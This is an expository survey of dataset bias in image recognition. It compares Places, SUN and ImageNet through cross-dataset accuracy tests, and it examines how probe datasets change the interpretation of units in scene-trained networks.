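Even a naming test free of resolution traces would not show how any one class differs between datasets, because its accuracy is averaged over all images. A few very different classes could produce that accuracy while the rest looked identical. Class labels help only if the researcher also reports the result for each class, as in the test with car crops. A difference that identifies a dataset also may not affect recognition. Saleknia and Sabokrou sharpened DataComp images with an upscaling program that left their content unchanged. Both sets therefore pictured each class the same way, but a fine-tuned DINOv2 could still tell the sharpened images from the originals 95% of the time.

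### Crossing the training and test sets

Torralba and Efros also ran the first broad cross-dataset tests, on cars and people in six datasets. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the test images with cars above those without. Car classifiers averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. The one trained on ImageNet scored 57.4% on ImageNet, 52.3% on Caltech101 and 11.4% on SUN09, a version of SUN with labelled objects.

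SUN09 was a hard test for every classifier, however, and even the one trained on it scored only 28.2%. Comparing classifiers on the same test set is therefore fairer. On SUN09, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 11.4%, about 17 points lower than the one trained on SUN09. On ImageNet, the classifier trained on SUN09 scored 14.6%, about 43 points lower than the 57.4% scored by the one trained on ImageNet.

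Torralba and Efros also expressed the mismatch as an exchange rate. If AP(i, j, n) is the average precision on dataset j after training on n examples from dataset i, the value α of an example from i is the number for which

AP(j, j, n) = AP(i, j, n/α).

For detecting cars in SUN09, one ImageNet training example was as useful as 0.17 of a SUN09 example, so it took about six ImageNet cars to replace one from SUN09. A SUN09 example was as useful as 0.41 of an ImageNet example for detecting cars in ImageNet. The detectors used hand-designed image features, which deep networks have since replaced, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

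Zhou and colleagues made the closest comparison of Places with ImageNet in 2014. They trained one classifier on each of Places, SUN and the full ImageNet, using the 88 scene classes the three share, and tested each classifier on all three.

| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Places | Trained on SUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.6% | 60.3% | 49.2% |
| SUN | 62.8% | 69.5% | 63.3% |
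| Places | 44.6% | 54.2% | 37.0% |

The original chart's panel titles and caption list the test sets in different orders. The table follows the titles, because the caption's order would mean that classifiers trained on SUN performed worst when tested on SUN.

All three classifiers did worst on Places, even the one trained on it, which fits the greater variety of its pictures. The Places classifier's lower score there therefore doesn't mean that it had learned the classes of ImageNet or SUN better than its own. The useful comparisons are again along each row, where the test set is the same. Training on Places instead of ImageNet lowered the score on the ImageNet test set by 5.3 points, while training on ImageNet instead of Places lowered the score on the Places test set by 9.6 points.

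The amount of training data complicates both comparisons. The table gives the results with all available images, and Places had many more than ImageNet, which had more than SUN. This explains how the classifier trained on Places could beat the one trained on SUN on SUN's own test set. With equal numbers of training images, the classifier trained on the test set's own dataset did best in all three cases. Because Places had more training data, the 5.3-point gap on ImageNet probably understates the mismatch, and the 9.6-point gap on Places probably overstates it.

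Another limitation is that all these classifiers used features from the same network, trained on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on those features for each dataset, so a network trained entirely on Places might do better or worse on ImageNet than the linear classifier trained on Places did. The choice of features matters. In the same paper, a network trained on Places from the start scored 50.0% on 205 Places classes, while a linear classifier on ImageNet features scored 40.8%.

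In their later paper on Places, Zhou and colleagues tested Places-trained networks on the same 205 classes in SUN, without training them on any SUN photographs. AlexNet got 67.5% right. A linear classifier that used ImageNet features and was trained on 50 SUN images per class got 49.6%. The Places class list came from SUN, so the names and definitions matched closely, and scene classes transferred well between the two datasets.

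The 88 classes are all places, so the table compares only scene pictures. Tommasi and colleagues also tested object classes, using the 40 from their naming test and 15 training images per class. With AlexNet features, a classifier trained on ImageNet recognized 64.1% of the Caltech256 images but only 22.7% of the SUN images. A classifier trained on SUN recognized 30.1% of the SUN images and 23.2% of the ImageNet images, while the one trained on ImageNet recognized about 65% of the ImageNet images. That gap of about 42 points is far larger than any in the 88-class table. Part of it may come from the features, which AlexNet had learned from ImageNet pictures.

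The mismatch also varied from class to class. For classifiers trained on Caltech256, motorcycles and cars were among the classes that lost the most accuracy on other datasets. With the older edge-based description, steering wheels, windmills, bathtubs, lighthouses and skyscrapers were easier to recognize in SUN or ImageNet than in Caltech256 itself. Tommasi and colleagues point out that these objects fill most of the picture in every dataset. This suggests that object size is one cause of the mismatch, but the classes differ in other ways too.

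### Holding the negatives fixed

A car detector has to separate pictures with cars from pictures without them. When researchers test it on another dataset, both groups change, so accuracy might fall because the cars are unfamiliar or because the pictures without cars are. Negative-set bias concerns the pictures without cars, and researchers can measure it by changing only those.

Tommasi and colleagues trained a cow detector on each of four datasets, using 30 pictures with cows and 1,000 without, and tested each detector on 18 pictures with cows and 1,000 without. The detector trained on SUN had an average precision of 40.1% on SUN, but its score was on average 59.7% lower on the other datasets. When the team kept the cow pictures from the other datasets but took all the pictures without cows from SUN, the drop shrank to 31.9%.

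Nearly half of the original drop therefore depended on the negatives. The effect differed between test sets:

| Source of the cow pictures | Negatives from the same dataset | Negatives from SUN |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC07 (everyday scenes) | 12.8% | 25.7% |
| ETH80 (laboratory photographs of toys and other objects) | 12.1% | 12.8% |
| MSRCORID (object photographs) | 23.6% | 43.3% |

On ETH80, changing the negatives hardly helped, so the drop there probably came from the cow pictures themselves. On MSRCORID, the change raised the detector's score above its score on SUN's own cows, but that result may be inflated. When the cows come from one dataset and the negatives from another, a detector can gain from any general difference between the two, such as large central objects in one and cluttered scenes in the other. The fixed-negatives test may therefore overstate how much of the drop the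 negatives caused. The exact percentages, though averaged over ten random selections, are also uncertain because each test had only 18 cow pictures.

An earlier test by Torralba and Efros avoids this problem by keeping the car pictures from the detector's own dataset and drawing the negatives, the pictures without cars, from all six datasets. Average precision for the detector trained on SUN09 fell from 67.6% to 53.8%, so it must have mistaken some of the new negatives for cars. If the new negatives had only looked unfamiliar, they should have been easier to reject, and the score should have risen. The ImageNet detector's score rose slightly, from 60.5% to 65.2%, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of ImageNet's negatives. In this test, the scene dataset's negatives prepared a detector less well to reject pictures without cars than ImageNet's did.

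### Changing the size of the object

Herranz and colleagues, who had found that objects in SUN are much smaller than in ImageNet, tested how object size affects networks trained on each kind of picture. They chose the 75 most frequent object classes in SUN397, such as armchairs and streetlights, with 100 images of each. They centred each object and enlarged it to fill the frame, then shrank it in steps to 10% of that size. They did this once with the background masked out and once with it left in, so that shrinking the object brought more of the scene into view. They took features from two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, then trained a linear classifier to recognize the objects in half of the images and tested it on the other half.

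With the background masked, both networks did best when the object was above about 70% to 80% of full size. The ImageNet network did slightly better in this range, even though the Places network had been trained on more objects like these. Herranz and colleagues suggest that similar object sizes in training may matter more than similar object classes. As the objects shrank, both networks got worse at about the same rate.

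With the background visible, the two networks did about equally well on large objects, and both did worse than when the background was masked. On small objects, the Places network did much better. This advantage came from the surroundings, because with the background masked it did no better on small objects than the ImageNet network. For example, it may have recognized a street and inferred a streetlight. If so, its classifier's "streetlight" score would partly measure how much a picture looks like a street.

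Herranz and colleagues had outlines of the objects and could remove everything else, so this experiment separates the effect of an object's size from the effect of its surroundings. An ordinary cross-dataset test between SUN and ImageNet changes both together. The masked objects have an artificial blank background, which was rare in both networks' training images, so the test is better for comparing the networks than for predicting their accuracy on ordinary photographs.

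Herranz and colleagues then tried the reverse and cut scene photographs into patches, which look more like object pictures. The Places network recognized scenes best from the whole image, while the ImageNet network did best on patches of intermediate size and overtook the Places network once a patch covered less than about 35% of the photograph's width. The two networks together reached 64.1% accuracy on SUN397 when the Places network was given whole images and the ImageNet network was given patches. Combining seven sizes, the Places network alone reached 63.8% and the ImageNet network alone reached 58.7%. ImageNet features therefore seemed weak on scenes partly because the network was shown whole scenes.

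### Results on newer models

Most newer cross-dataset tests no longer pair Places with ImageNet, but several of them isolate causes that the early experiments did not separate.

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, kept the ImageNet-1K classes but took the pictures from LAION, a collection of 400 million web images with captions. They searched for captions that contained a class name and were close in meaning to its WordNet definition, and found 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes. Networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNets, Vision Transformers and ConvNeXts, scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet's validation set. Both tests used the same list of possible answers, so a different set of rival classes cannot explain the drop.

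Some captions may name things that the picture doesn't show, which would lower any classifier's score. To check, Shirali and Hardt ran CLIP on both sets, and its accuracy differed by only 2%. This suggests that the LAION images were not much harder, although CLIP had an advantage because LAION's makers had used it to filter the collection. Pictures of the same class were also more varied in the LAION version, and the networks did worst on the classes where this difference was largest.

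Shirali and Hardt trace the difference to how people chose the images. ImageNet's workers looked at each photograph before accepting it, so they could favour typical-looking examples. A caption search cannot do this directly because it never uses the picture. ImageNetV2, a later attempt to rebuild ImageNet's test set, supports their explanation. Its versions that included images fewer workers had accepted were more like the LAION set. The workers who built Places also looked at each photograph, so the same mechanism may have made its classes more uniform than the places themselves, despite the adjectives used in the searches.

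Modern training methods have not removed the advantage of familiar data. Liu and He trained a network on each of six large image collections, without class labels, by having it match altered copies of the same image. On every collection, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error. A network trained on an equal mixture of all six had the lowest average error. But the error measures how well a network matches images, so a lower error need not mean better recognition of any class.

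*AcrossPlace* (2026) keeps even the individual places the same. In one test, a model must find the photograph of a place that fits a written description. After training on places, SigLIP2, a model that matches images with text, ranked the right photograph first for 19.7% of the descriptions. This fell to 12.3% when the benchmark replaced each photograph with an independent one of the same place. Only the photographs had changed, so the difference must come from them. However, the descriptions were written from the original photographs and may mention details that only those show. Without the extra training on places, SigLIP2 showed no clear drop in one version of the test, but another model, BLIP, showed one.

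Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a drop comes from labels in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*. They trained the same object detector on each of four datasets, two of varied everyday pictures and two of street scenes photographed from cars. They first scored only the classes with matching names, then also accepted answers whose names were close enough in meaning to the correct one. This raised the cross-dataset scores by only 0.012 to 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the large drops remained, so differences in naming were a minor cause here. The method would not detect label bias behind a shared name such as "elevator", because the names already match.

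*Align or Fail* (2026) tested three systems built on CLIP that accept any class name as text instead of using a fixed list. The systems labelled regions of pictures in ADE20K, a scene dataset, and all three did better on classes that also appear in COCO than on the rest. The best, CAT-Seg, scored 50.4 on the shared classes and 30.5 on the others. COCO's classes are mostly common objects with clear outlines, so they may be easier to label. Comparing the same two groups of classes in a system trained on ADE20K would show how much of the 20-point gap comes from the classes themselves.

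## Comparing the insides of networks trained on scenes and on objects

A drop in accuracy shows that a class learned from one dataset fits another badly, but it doesn't show what differs inside the classifier. To look for that difference, researchers train two networks with the same architecture on different pictures, then compare them layer by layer or unit by unit. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compares two AlexNets, each trained from scratch on a single dataset. One learned the ImageNet-1K classes, and the other learned 205 scene classes from 2.4 million Places images, nearly twice as many as ImageNet-1K contains.

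### Early layers agree and late layers differ

The team ran a pool of 100,000 images from ImageNet's test set and 108,000 from SUN through both networks. For each layer, they found the 100 images with the highest average activation and counted how many came from ImageNet. Since ImageNet supplied 48% of the pool, a layer that responded equally to both kinds of picture should have about 48 ImageNet images in its top 100, give or take ten.

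At pool2, an early layer, the share was 55% in the ImageNet network and 47% in the Places network, so neither differed clearly from chance. At fc7, the last layer before the logits, it was 78% in the ImageNet network and 24% in the Places network. The gap was large from the fourth convolutional layer onwards.

The scene pictures came from SUN, not Places, so the Places network was not simply responding to its own collection. But the ImageNet network's test images came from the same collection as its training images, so some of the 78% may reflect the general look of ImageNet pictures. An average over a whole layer also doesn't show what in the pictures caused the response.

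*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) instead joins the fronts of different networks to the back of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. A linear layer between the halves, trained on ImageNet pictures, translates one network's activations into the other's. Without this layer, the joined network gets more than 99% of its answers wrong, because separately trained networks don't put the same information in the same channels. The table gives the error on ImageNet's validation set, where the intact AlexNet's is 43%.

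| Last layer taken from the front network | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on Places | Front trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Conv4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first column of results shows how much accuracy is lost by joining any two separately trained networks. Compared with this baseline, using the Places layers loses almost no additional accuracy up to Conv2, but 15 points more at Conv5. Adding ImageNet pictures to the training set removes most of this difference. The test only joins a Places front to an ImageNet back, so it measures how much of the information needed for ImageNet's classes the Places layers keep. They may, for example, have lost the details that distinguish dog breeds, which no scene class needs. Joining an ImageNet front to a Places back could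 give a different result.

### What remains when a scene is stripped down

Zhou and colleagues reduced photographs to "minimal images" to find out which parts the Places network depended on. They started with a photograph that the network classified correctly and divided it into segments. They tested the removal of each segment separately, then permanently deleted the one whose removal lowered the correct class's score the least. They repeated this on what remained until the network gave a wrong answer. The result is a picture with roughly the least content that the network needs to classify the scene correctly.

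In the first version of the experiment, a program drew the segments. The second version used outlines that people had drawn and named in SUN, so the remaining objects could be counted. A bed remained in 87% of bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. A bookcase remained in 96% of bookstores and books in 68%. Paintings remained in 81% of art galleries, and a carousel remained in 75% of amusement parks.

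The network evidently relied on objects, although nobody had given it object labels. It is harder to tell from the percentages how much it used each one. If a bed and a bedside lamp are each enough to identify a bedroom, the method deletes whichever lowers the score less at that step, and the other then looks indispensable. A wall that drops out of most minimal images may still raise the score of the full photograph. Removing segments also produces pictures unlike any in the training set. Zhou and colleagues give these figures only for the Places network, so they don't show whether an ImageNet network would depend on the same objects.

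### Counting object detectors

The team compared individual units in both networks. For each unit, they used a mixed pool of images like the first and selected the images that activated the unit most. They covered an 11-pixel-wide square of each image at about 5,000 positions, one at a time, and recorded how much the activation changed. This showed which part of the image caused the response.

Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw 60 of these image regions for each unit. They named what the regions had in common, marked any that didn't fit, and put the concept into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to objects and whole scenes. The team kept the units for which more than 75% of the regions fitted the name. This left about 60% of the units in each layer.

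The Places network had more units for objects and scenes, and the ImageNet network had more for colours, simple elements and parts of objects. In the last convolutional stage of the Places network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs at the same stage and several more for dogs' legs and bodies.

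Object size may explain some of this. In both networks, the image region that drove a unit in this stage averaged about 70 pixels wide, roughly a third of the input's width. A region that size can contain a whole lamp in a photograph of a living room, but only part of the object in a typical ImageNet picture, where the object's bounding box fills about half the frame. Camera distance alone could therefore give one network more whole-object units and the other more part units, even if their regions were the same size.

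*Network Dissection* (2017) replaces the workers with an automatic score, which makes much larger networks practical to compare. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled most concepts pixel by pixel. For a unit u and a concept c, let M(u, x) be the pixels of image x where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%, and L(c, x) the pixels that people labelled c. The score is the intersection over union,

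IoU(u, c) = Σ |M(u, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(u, x) ∪ L(c, x)|,

where both sums run over the images. A unit counts as a detector of its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04, so both the name and the count depend on which concepts Broden contains. The threshold is low, but Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found that changing it did not alter the order of the networks.

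Across five architectures, they found more distinct concepts in networks trained on Places than in those trained on ImageNet. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the numbers of object detectors for two of them:

| Network | Training data | Object detectors | Distinct objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
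| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Training AlexNet on Places rather than ImageNet gave it a wider variety of object detectors and more of them in total. In the deeper ResNet, Places training gave a slightly wider variety but fewer in total. The claim that scene networks contain more object detectors therefore holds for AlexNet, but for the ResNet it depends on whether one counts distinct objects or all detectors. The networks differ more clearly in which objects they detect than in how many. Dogs were the most common detected object in both ImageNet networks, while water came first in the Places AlexNet and airplanes in the Places ResNet.

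The AlexNet result is probably not due to chance in training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a Places AlexNet three more times from different random starts, the number of detectors hardly changed. But adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. So two networks with the same architecture are comparable only if their training settings also match.

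A more basic problem with counting units is that a low count does not prove that a network lacks information about an object. In the same paper, the team replaced the 256 channels of a Places AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random combinations of those channels, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of distinct detectors fell by 80%, but when the team retrained the later layers on the rotated channels, accuracy was almost the same as with the originals (51.7% against 51.9%). An ImageNet network with no lamp unit might therefore still represent lamps through a combination of units.

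Fine-tuning, which continues a trained network's training on new data, shows how its units change. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places, 139 of its 256 last-layer units kept their concept, and 135 did when they went from Places to ImageNet. In the move to Places, one unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls, and two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which are common in scenes such as pastures. Of the 117 units that changed, 47 had a new concept similar in shape to the old one, 31 in texture and 18 in colour. Fine-tuning seems to have adapted existing detectors more than it created new ones. But units can also change concept during ordinary training on one dataset, so a proper control would be to continue training on the old pictures for just as long.

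### Why the rival classes matter

The different vocabularies make sense given what a classifier's last layer computes. If h is the list of activations that reaches this layer, the logit of class c is

z(c) = w(c) · h + b(c),

where w(c) contains one weight per activation and b(c) is a constant. The probabilities of two classes A and B have the same denominator, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. Taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

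log [ p(A) / p(B) ] = (w(A) − w(B)) · h + b(A) − b(B).

Only the differences between the weights and between the constants remain. An activation with the same weight in both classes has no effect on the choice between them, however strong it is.

For a picture of class A, training tries to reduce −log p(A), which equals

log( 1 + Σ exp( −[ (w(A) − w(k)) · h + b(A) − b(k) ] ) ),

where the sum runs over every other class k. This is why training rewards whatever separates A from its listed rivals. Training also reaches the earlier layers through h, and the change in h that reduces the loss fastest is in the direction

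Σ p(k) (w(A) − w(k)).

Each rival class is weighted by the probability that the network currently gives it, so a class that the network never confuses with A has almost no influence.

Suppose, for example, that only two activations reach the last layer. One is 1 if the picture shows walls with windows and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for a steeple. The classes are "church", "dog" and "hammer". "Church" can have a weight of 4 for walls, a weight of 0 for a steeple and a constant of −2, while the other two classes have only zeros. The log-odds of "church" against "dog" are 2 for any church with visible walls and −2 for a dog, so the network separates churches from the other two classes without using steeples. It would also give a town hall log-odds of 2 in favour of "church".

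Now add "town hall" to the list. Its pictures show walls too, so it also gets a weight of 4 for walls, with a constant of −2. The two wall weights cancel, and "church" needs something else. A weight of 4 for the steeple and a constant of −4 will do:

| Photograph | Logit of "church" | Logit of "town hall" | Logit of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church with a steeple in view | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Church with no steeple in view | 0 | 2 | 0 |
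| Town hall | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The important row is the church with no steeple in view. The first network classifies it as a church and the second as a town hall, although both could have been trained on the same church photographs. The difference would be less clear-cut in real training. Steeples also help to tell churches from dogs, so the first network would probably give them some weight, and ImageNet-1K includes a few other buildings, such as palaces and mosques. Still, a network trained mostly on animals and artefacts has less need to learn what distinguishes one building from another than a network trained on places.

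The Places network provides some evidence for this. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues asked whether its object detectors corresponded to the most common objects or to the most useful ones. Using 8,220 fully annotated SUN images, they counted how often each object appeared and for how many scene classes it was the single most informative object. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with frequency and 0.84 with usefulness. Common objects are often useful too, so the two explanations overlap, but the difference is in the direction expected from the log-odds.

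### Separating the pictures from the labels

Comparing Places with ImageNet cannot isolate the effect of rival classes, because the two datasets differ in their pictures, labels and number of classes. The original pair of AlexNets also had different numbers of training images. The extra object detectors in the Places network could come from the scene labels, which are easier to predict if the network can tell rooms apart by their furniture, or from the scene photographs, which contain more objects. A cleaner experiment would train two networks on the same photographs with different labels, so that a picture of a bedroom was labelled "bedroom" for one and "bed" for the other.

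Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, come close to this, although all their pictures are from ImageNet. They replaced its 1,000 classes with between 2 and 64 broad ones and left the images, architecture and training settings unchanged. To make the broad classes, they took the features of an already trained network and found the directions in which the images varied most. They then split the images at the median along each direction, so three splits give eight classes.

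The labels alone changed how the networks organized the pictures. Four of the broad groups overlapped in an AlexNet trained on the usual 1,000 classes, while a coarse network trained on those four groups separated them, as expected from its task. But keeping only the main directions of variation in the 1,000-class network did not reproduce the coarse network's pattern of similarities, so the coarse network had not just learned a simplified version of the same features. The content of the classes mattered as well as their number. Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched brain responses to images at least as well as the 1,000-class network, but when the classes came from raw pixel values, the match was worse than for an untrained network. Mehta and Bonner compared patterns across whole layers, so their results don't show whether labels also change the number of object detectors.

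Such changes might not show up in accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) reports that ResNet-50s first trained on finer subdivisions of ImageNet's classes and then fine-tuned on the usual 1,000 had error rates between 23.4% and 23.8%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary labels.

Self-supervised training uses no labels, so it isolates the effect of the pictures. In the contrastive form, a network learns to give similar features to different crops of the same image and different features to other images. Kotar, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Contrastive Self-Supervised Representation Learning Pipelines*, trained ResNet-50s this way on 1.3 million images each from Places365, ImageNet and two other sources. They then froze the networks and trained a single-layer classifier on the features. The best network for SUN397 was one trained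 on Places, and the best for Caltech101, an object dataset, was one trained on ImageNet. The pictures therefore make a difference even without labels, although labels still had an indirect influence because people had used them to choose the pictures.

In *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-50s on 118,000 images from each of three datasets, then used the frozen features to classify images from other datasets. The training images averaged 1.7 objects in ImageNet, 7.3 in COCO and 8.4 in OpenImages.

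| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on COCO | Trained on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small object pictures) | 83.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
| Pets | 68.9% | 62.6% | 59.3% |
| Places365 | 45.0% | 47.3% | 46.6% |
| SUN397 | 50.0% | 53.6% | 52.3% |

The object-trained network did better on objects and the scene-trained networks did better on scenes, by 2 to 10 points. Fine-tuning the networks for tasks such as outlining objects mostly removed these differences. Training on one kind of picture evidently had not prevented the networks from learning the other kind later.

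Researchers disagree about whether contrastive training suits scenes. *Unsupervised Object-Level Representation Learning from Scene Images* (2021) argues that this training relies on ImageNet's large single objects, because two crops of a crowded scene may show different things. Van Gansbeke and colleagues reply that crops made with the usual settings nearly always overlap. When they reduced the overlap between crops of COCO images, the resulting features worked almost as well.

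Comparisons of current architectures rarely include a network trained on Places. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares 17 ways of representing an image, including several recent transformers, but its only classifier trained on scene photographs is a ResNet-50, which it calls "the closest available model". Results from older networks may also depend on the images used for the comparison. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which covers 64 models and 23 datasets, finds that two models can be more alike on one dataset than on another, and that this happens more with label-trained models than with self-supervised ones.

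In the closest modern test, *A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Vision Transformers without labels on 241,000 images each from ImageNet, COCO (the scene dataset), a web collection and first-person video. They checked how well the networks' attention maps, which show the parts of an image that contribute most to its features, matched the outlines of objects. For two leading methods, DINO and iBOT, the match was worse after training on scenes or other pictures without a single main object. Networks with a better match also tended to do better on robot tasks that used their features (a correlation of 0.72).

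This result may be compatible with the 2014 finding that scene training produces more object detectors, because the two experiments measure different things. A detector count shows whether separate units respond to lamps, beds and buildings, while the attention test shows whether a network picks out an object from its background, which ImageNet's large, central objects make easy. The Places network was also trained with scene labels, which made it useful to tell one kind of furniture from another, while the transformers were trained without labels. The older self-supervised AlexNets that Zhou and colleagues examined in 2017 fit this explanation, since they had many texture detectors and few object detectors. But their training tasks, such as colouring grey pictures or solving jigsaw puzzles, were very different from DINO's, so a detector count for the newer transformers would be a better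 test.

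## Reading one network with different sets of images

Suppose that one unit in a trained network has the activation

a = 3 × (share of the picture that is sea) + 1 × (share of the picture that is tower).

In this invented example, a researcher who doesn't know this formula wants to name the unit by finding its top class, and can use either of two probe datasets. To keep the numbers simple, each dataset has two classes, and all the pictures in a class have the same make-up.

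| Probe dataset | Class | Sea | Tower | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Lighthouse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Places | Coast | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet | Lighthouse | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | Seashore | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the same network, the unit's top class is "lighthouse" with the Places photographs and "seashore" with the ImageNet photographs. "Seashore" is the better name for the unit, because the sea contributes 1.5 of a Places lighthouse's score of 1.6. The Places photographs show a small tower above a wide stretch of water, and the tower adds just enough to the score to put lighthouses ahead of coasts. In the ImageNet close-ups, the tower leaves little room for the sea.

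More Places photographs would not correct the mistake, because their averages would still be 1.6 and 1.5. The only sign of the mistake is the narrow gap between the two classes, which a researcher who records only the top class will miss.

### How the probe images enter the score

A unit's top class is based on labels for whole images, so it cannot show whether the unit responded to the tower or the water. Network Dissection uses intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the area where a unit is strongly active matches the area people outlined for a concept. If the unit is strongly active on 100 pixels, the outline covers 150 and the two areas share 50, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25.

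The choice of probe images affects which areas count as strongly active, as well as which names are available. "Strongly active" means the top 0.5% of a unit's activations over all the probe images, so every unit has a strongly active area on every probe dataset, even a dataset that contains nothing the unit normally detects.

The score also depends on how common the concept is. IoU cannot exceed the smaller of the unit's active area and the concept's area, divided by the larger. If the unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, a concept that covers 20% of them cannot score more than 0.5/20, or 0.025, even if the unit is active only on that concept. With the usual threshold of 0.04, only concepts that cover between about 0.02% and 12.5% of the pixels can pass, and a concept can fall inside this range in one dataset and outside it in another.

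A concept vector describes a concept by a combination of units. To make one for dogs, a researcher records a layer's activations h for images with and without dogs, then trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier answers "dog" when

v · h + b > 0,

and v is the concept vector, a direction in the space of activations. Researchers usually judge it by the classifier's accuracy or by its AUC, the probability that a random image with a dog scores higher than a random image without one. An AUC of 50% is guessing. To compare two vectors for the same concept, they use the cosine similarity,

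cos(v, w) = v · w / (|v| |w|),

which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

### One scene network and two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the lighthouse experiment on a real network, a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They examined it with ADE20K, which has 19,733 scene photographs, and with Pascal, which has 10,103 photographs of everyday life. People had labelled the objects and parts in both datasets.

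The team first used Network Dissection to name units in the layer before the logits. With both datasets, 123 units had a concept that passed the threshold. Of these, 60 (49%) got very different names from the two datasets according to the main text, or 69 (56%) according to the appendix, which lists them.

| Unit | Name and IoU with ADE20K | Name and IoU with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant, 0.082 | Potted plant, 0.194 |
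| 386 | Autobus, 0.067 | Bus, 0.200 |
| 446 | Pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |
| 384 | Washer, 0.043 | Bicycle, 0.201 |
| 257 | Tent, 0.042 | Bus, 0.279 |
| 239 | Pool table, 0.069 | Horse, 0.171 |

What counts as very different is a matter of judgement, and the 69 include two units whose labels changed only from "car" to "bus". The changes in seven other units are harder to dismiss. They were labelled "pool table" with ADE20K, but "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV" with Pascal. Seven pool-table detectors would be of little use in a network that classifies places. ADE20K's pool tables may share a feature, such as a large flat area of one strong colour, that activates many units.

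Ramaswamy and colleagues then explained whole classes. For each scene class, they trained a simple model to predict the network's answer from the labelled things in the image, with a penalty that kept the explanation short. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal. For a cornfield, they were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20K, but tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal. The explanation for "bedroom" changed less, and "bed" came first both times.

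The available names may also describe things that are harder to recognize than the class itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this difficulty with a ranking score that adjusts for how common each thing is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that includes ADE20K and Pascal, and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. Another explanation method described "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which scored lower than "bathroom". The network may therefore recognize bathrooms without first detecting any of these objects, even though a person would find each one a good clue.

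Finally, the team trained concept vectors for 32 common concepts. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20K and 88.1% on Pascal, but the two datasets' vectors for the same word were not very similar. Their average similarity is 0.078 in the text but 0.087 in a table, and the 32 individual values in the appendix agree with the table. The most similar pair was for "ceiling", at 0.267. For "sofa" the similarity was −0.009, although both classifiers had an AUC above 91%. By comparison, two random directions among this layer's 512 units would typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

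The photographs may not explain all of these low similarities. A linear classifier with 512 units to combine can often reach a high score in several ways, so two vectors trained on separate halves of ADE20K might also differ. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also tested only one scene network with these methods, so the exact shares may not apply to others.

### Could the units respond to several things?

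Many units in deep networks respond to more than one kind of thing. Unit 239 might detect both pool tables and horses, with each dataset revealing only one of the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring each of the 69 units for the name it got from the other dataset. With ADE20K, unit 239 scored 0.069 for "pool table" and 0.011 for "horse". With Pascal, it scored 0.171 for "horse" and 0.0 for "pool table". Only seven of the 69 units passed the threshold for both names on the same dataset, so the team concluded that units responding to several things did not explain the different names.

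The check is weaker than it looks because a concept missing from the probe dataset always has an IoU of 0, as Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect*. Sometimes the dataset does contain the concept, but under another name. Nine of the 69 units were labelled "bus" with Pascal, and all nine scored 0.0 for "bus" with ADE20K, which labels buses "autobus". The same happened to four "airplane" units and five "train" units, because ADE20K uses "plane" and "railroad train". The zeros for these 18 units probably reflect a difference in vocabulary.

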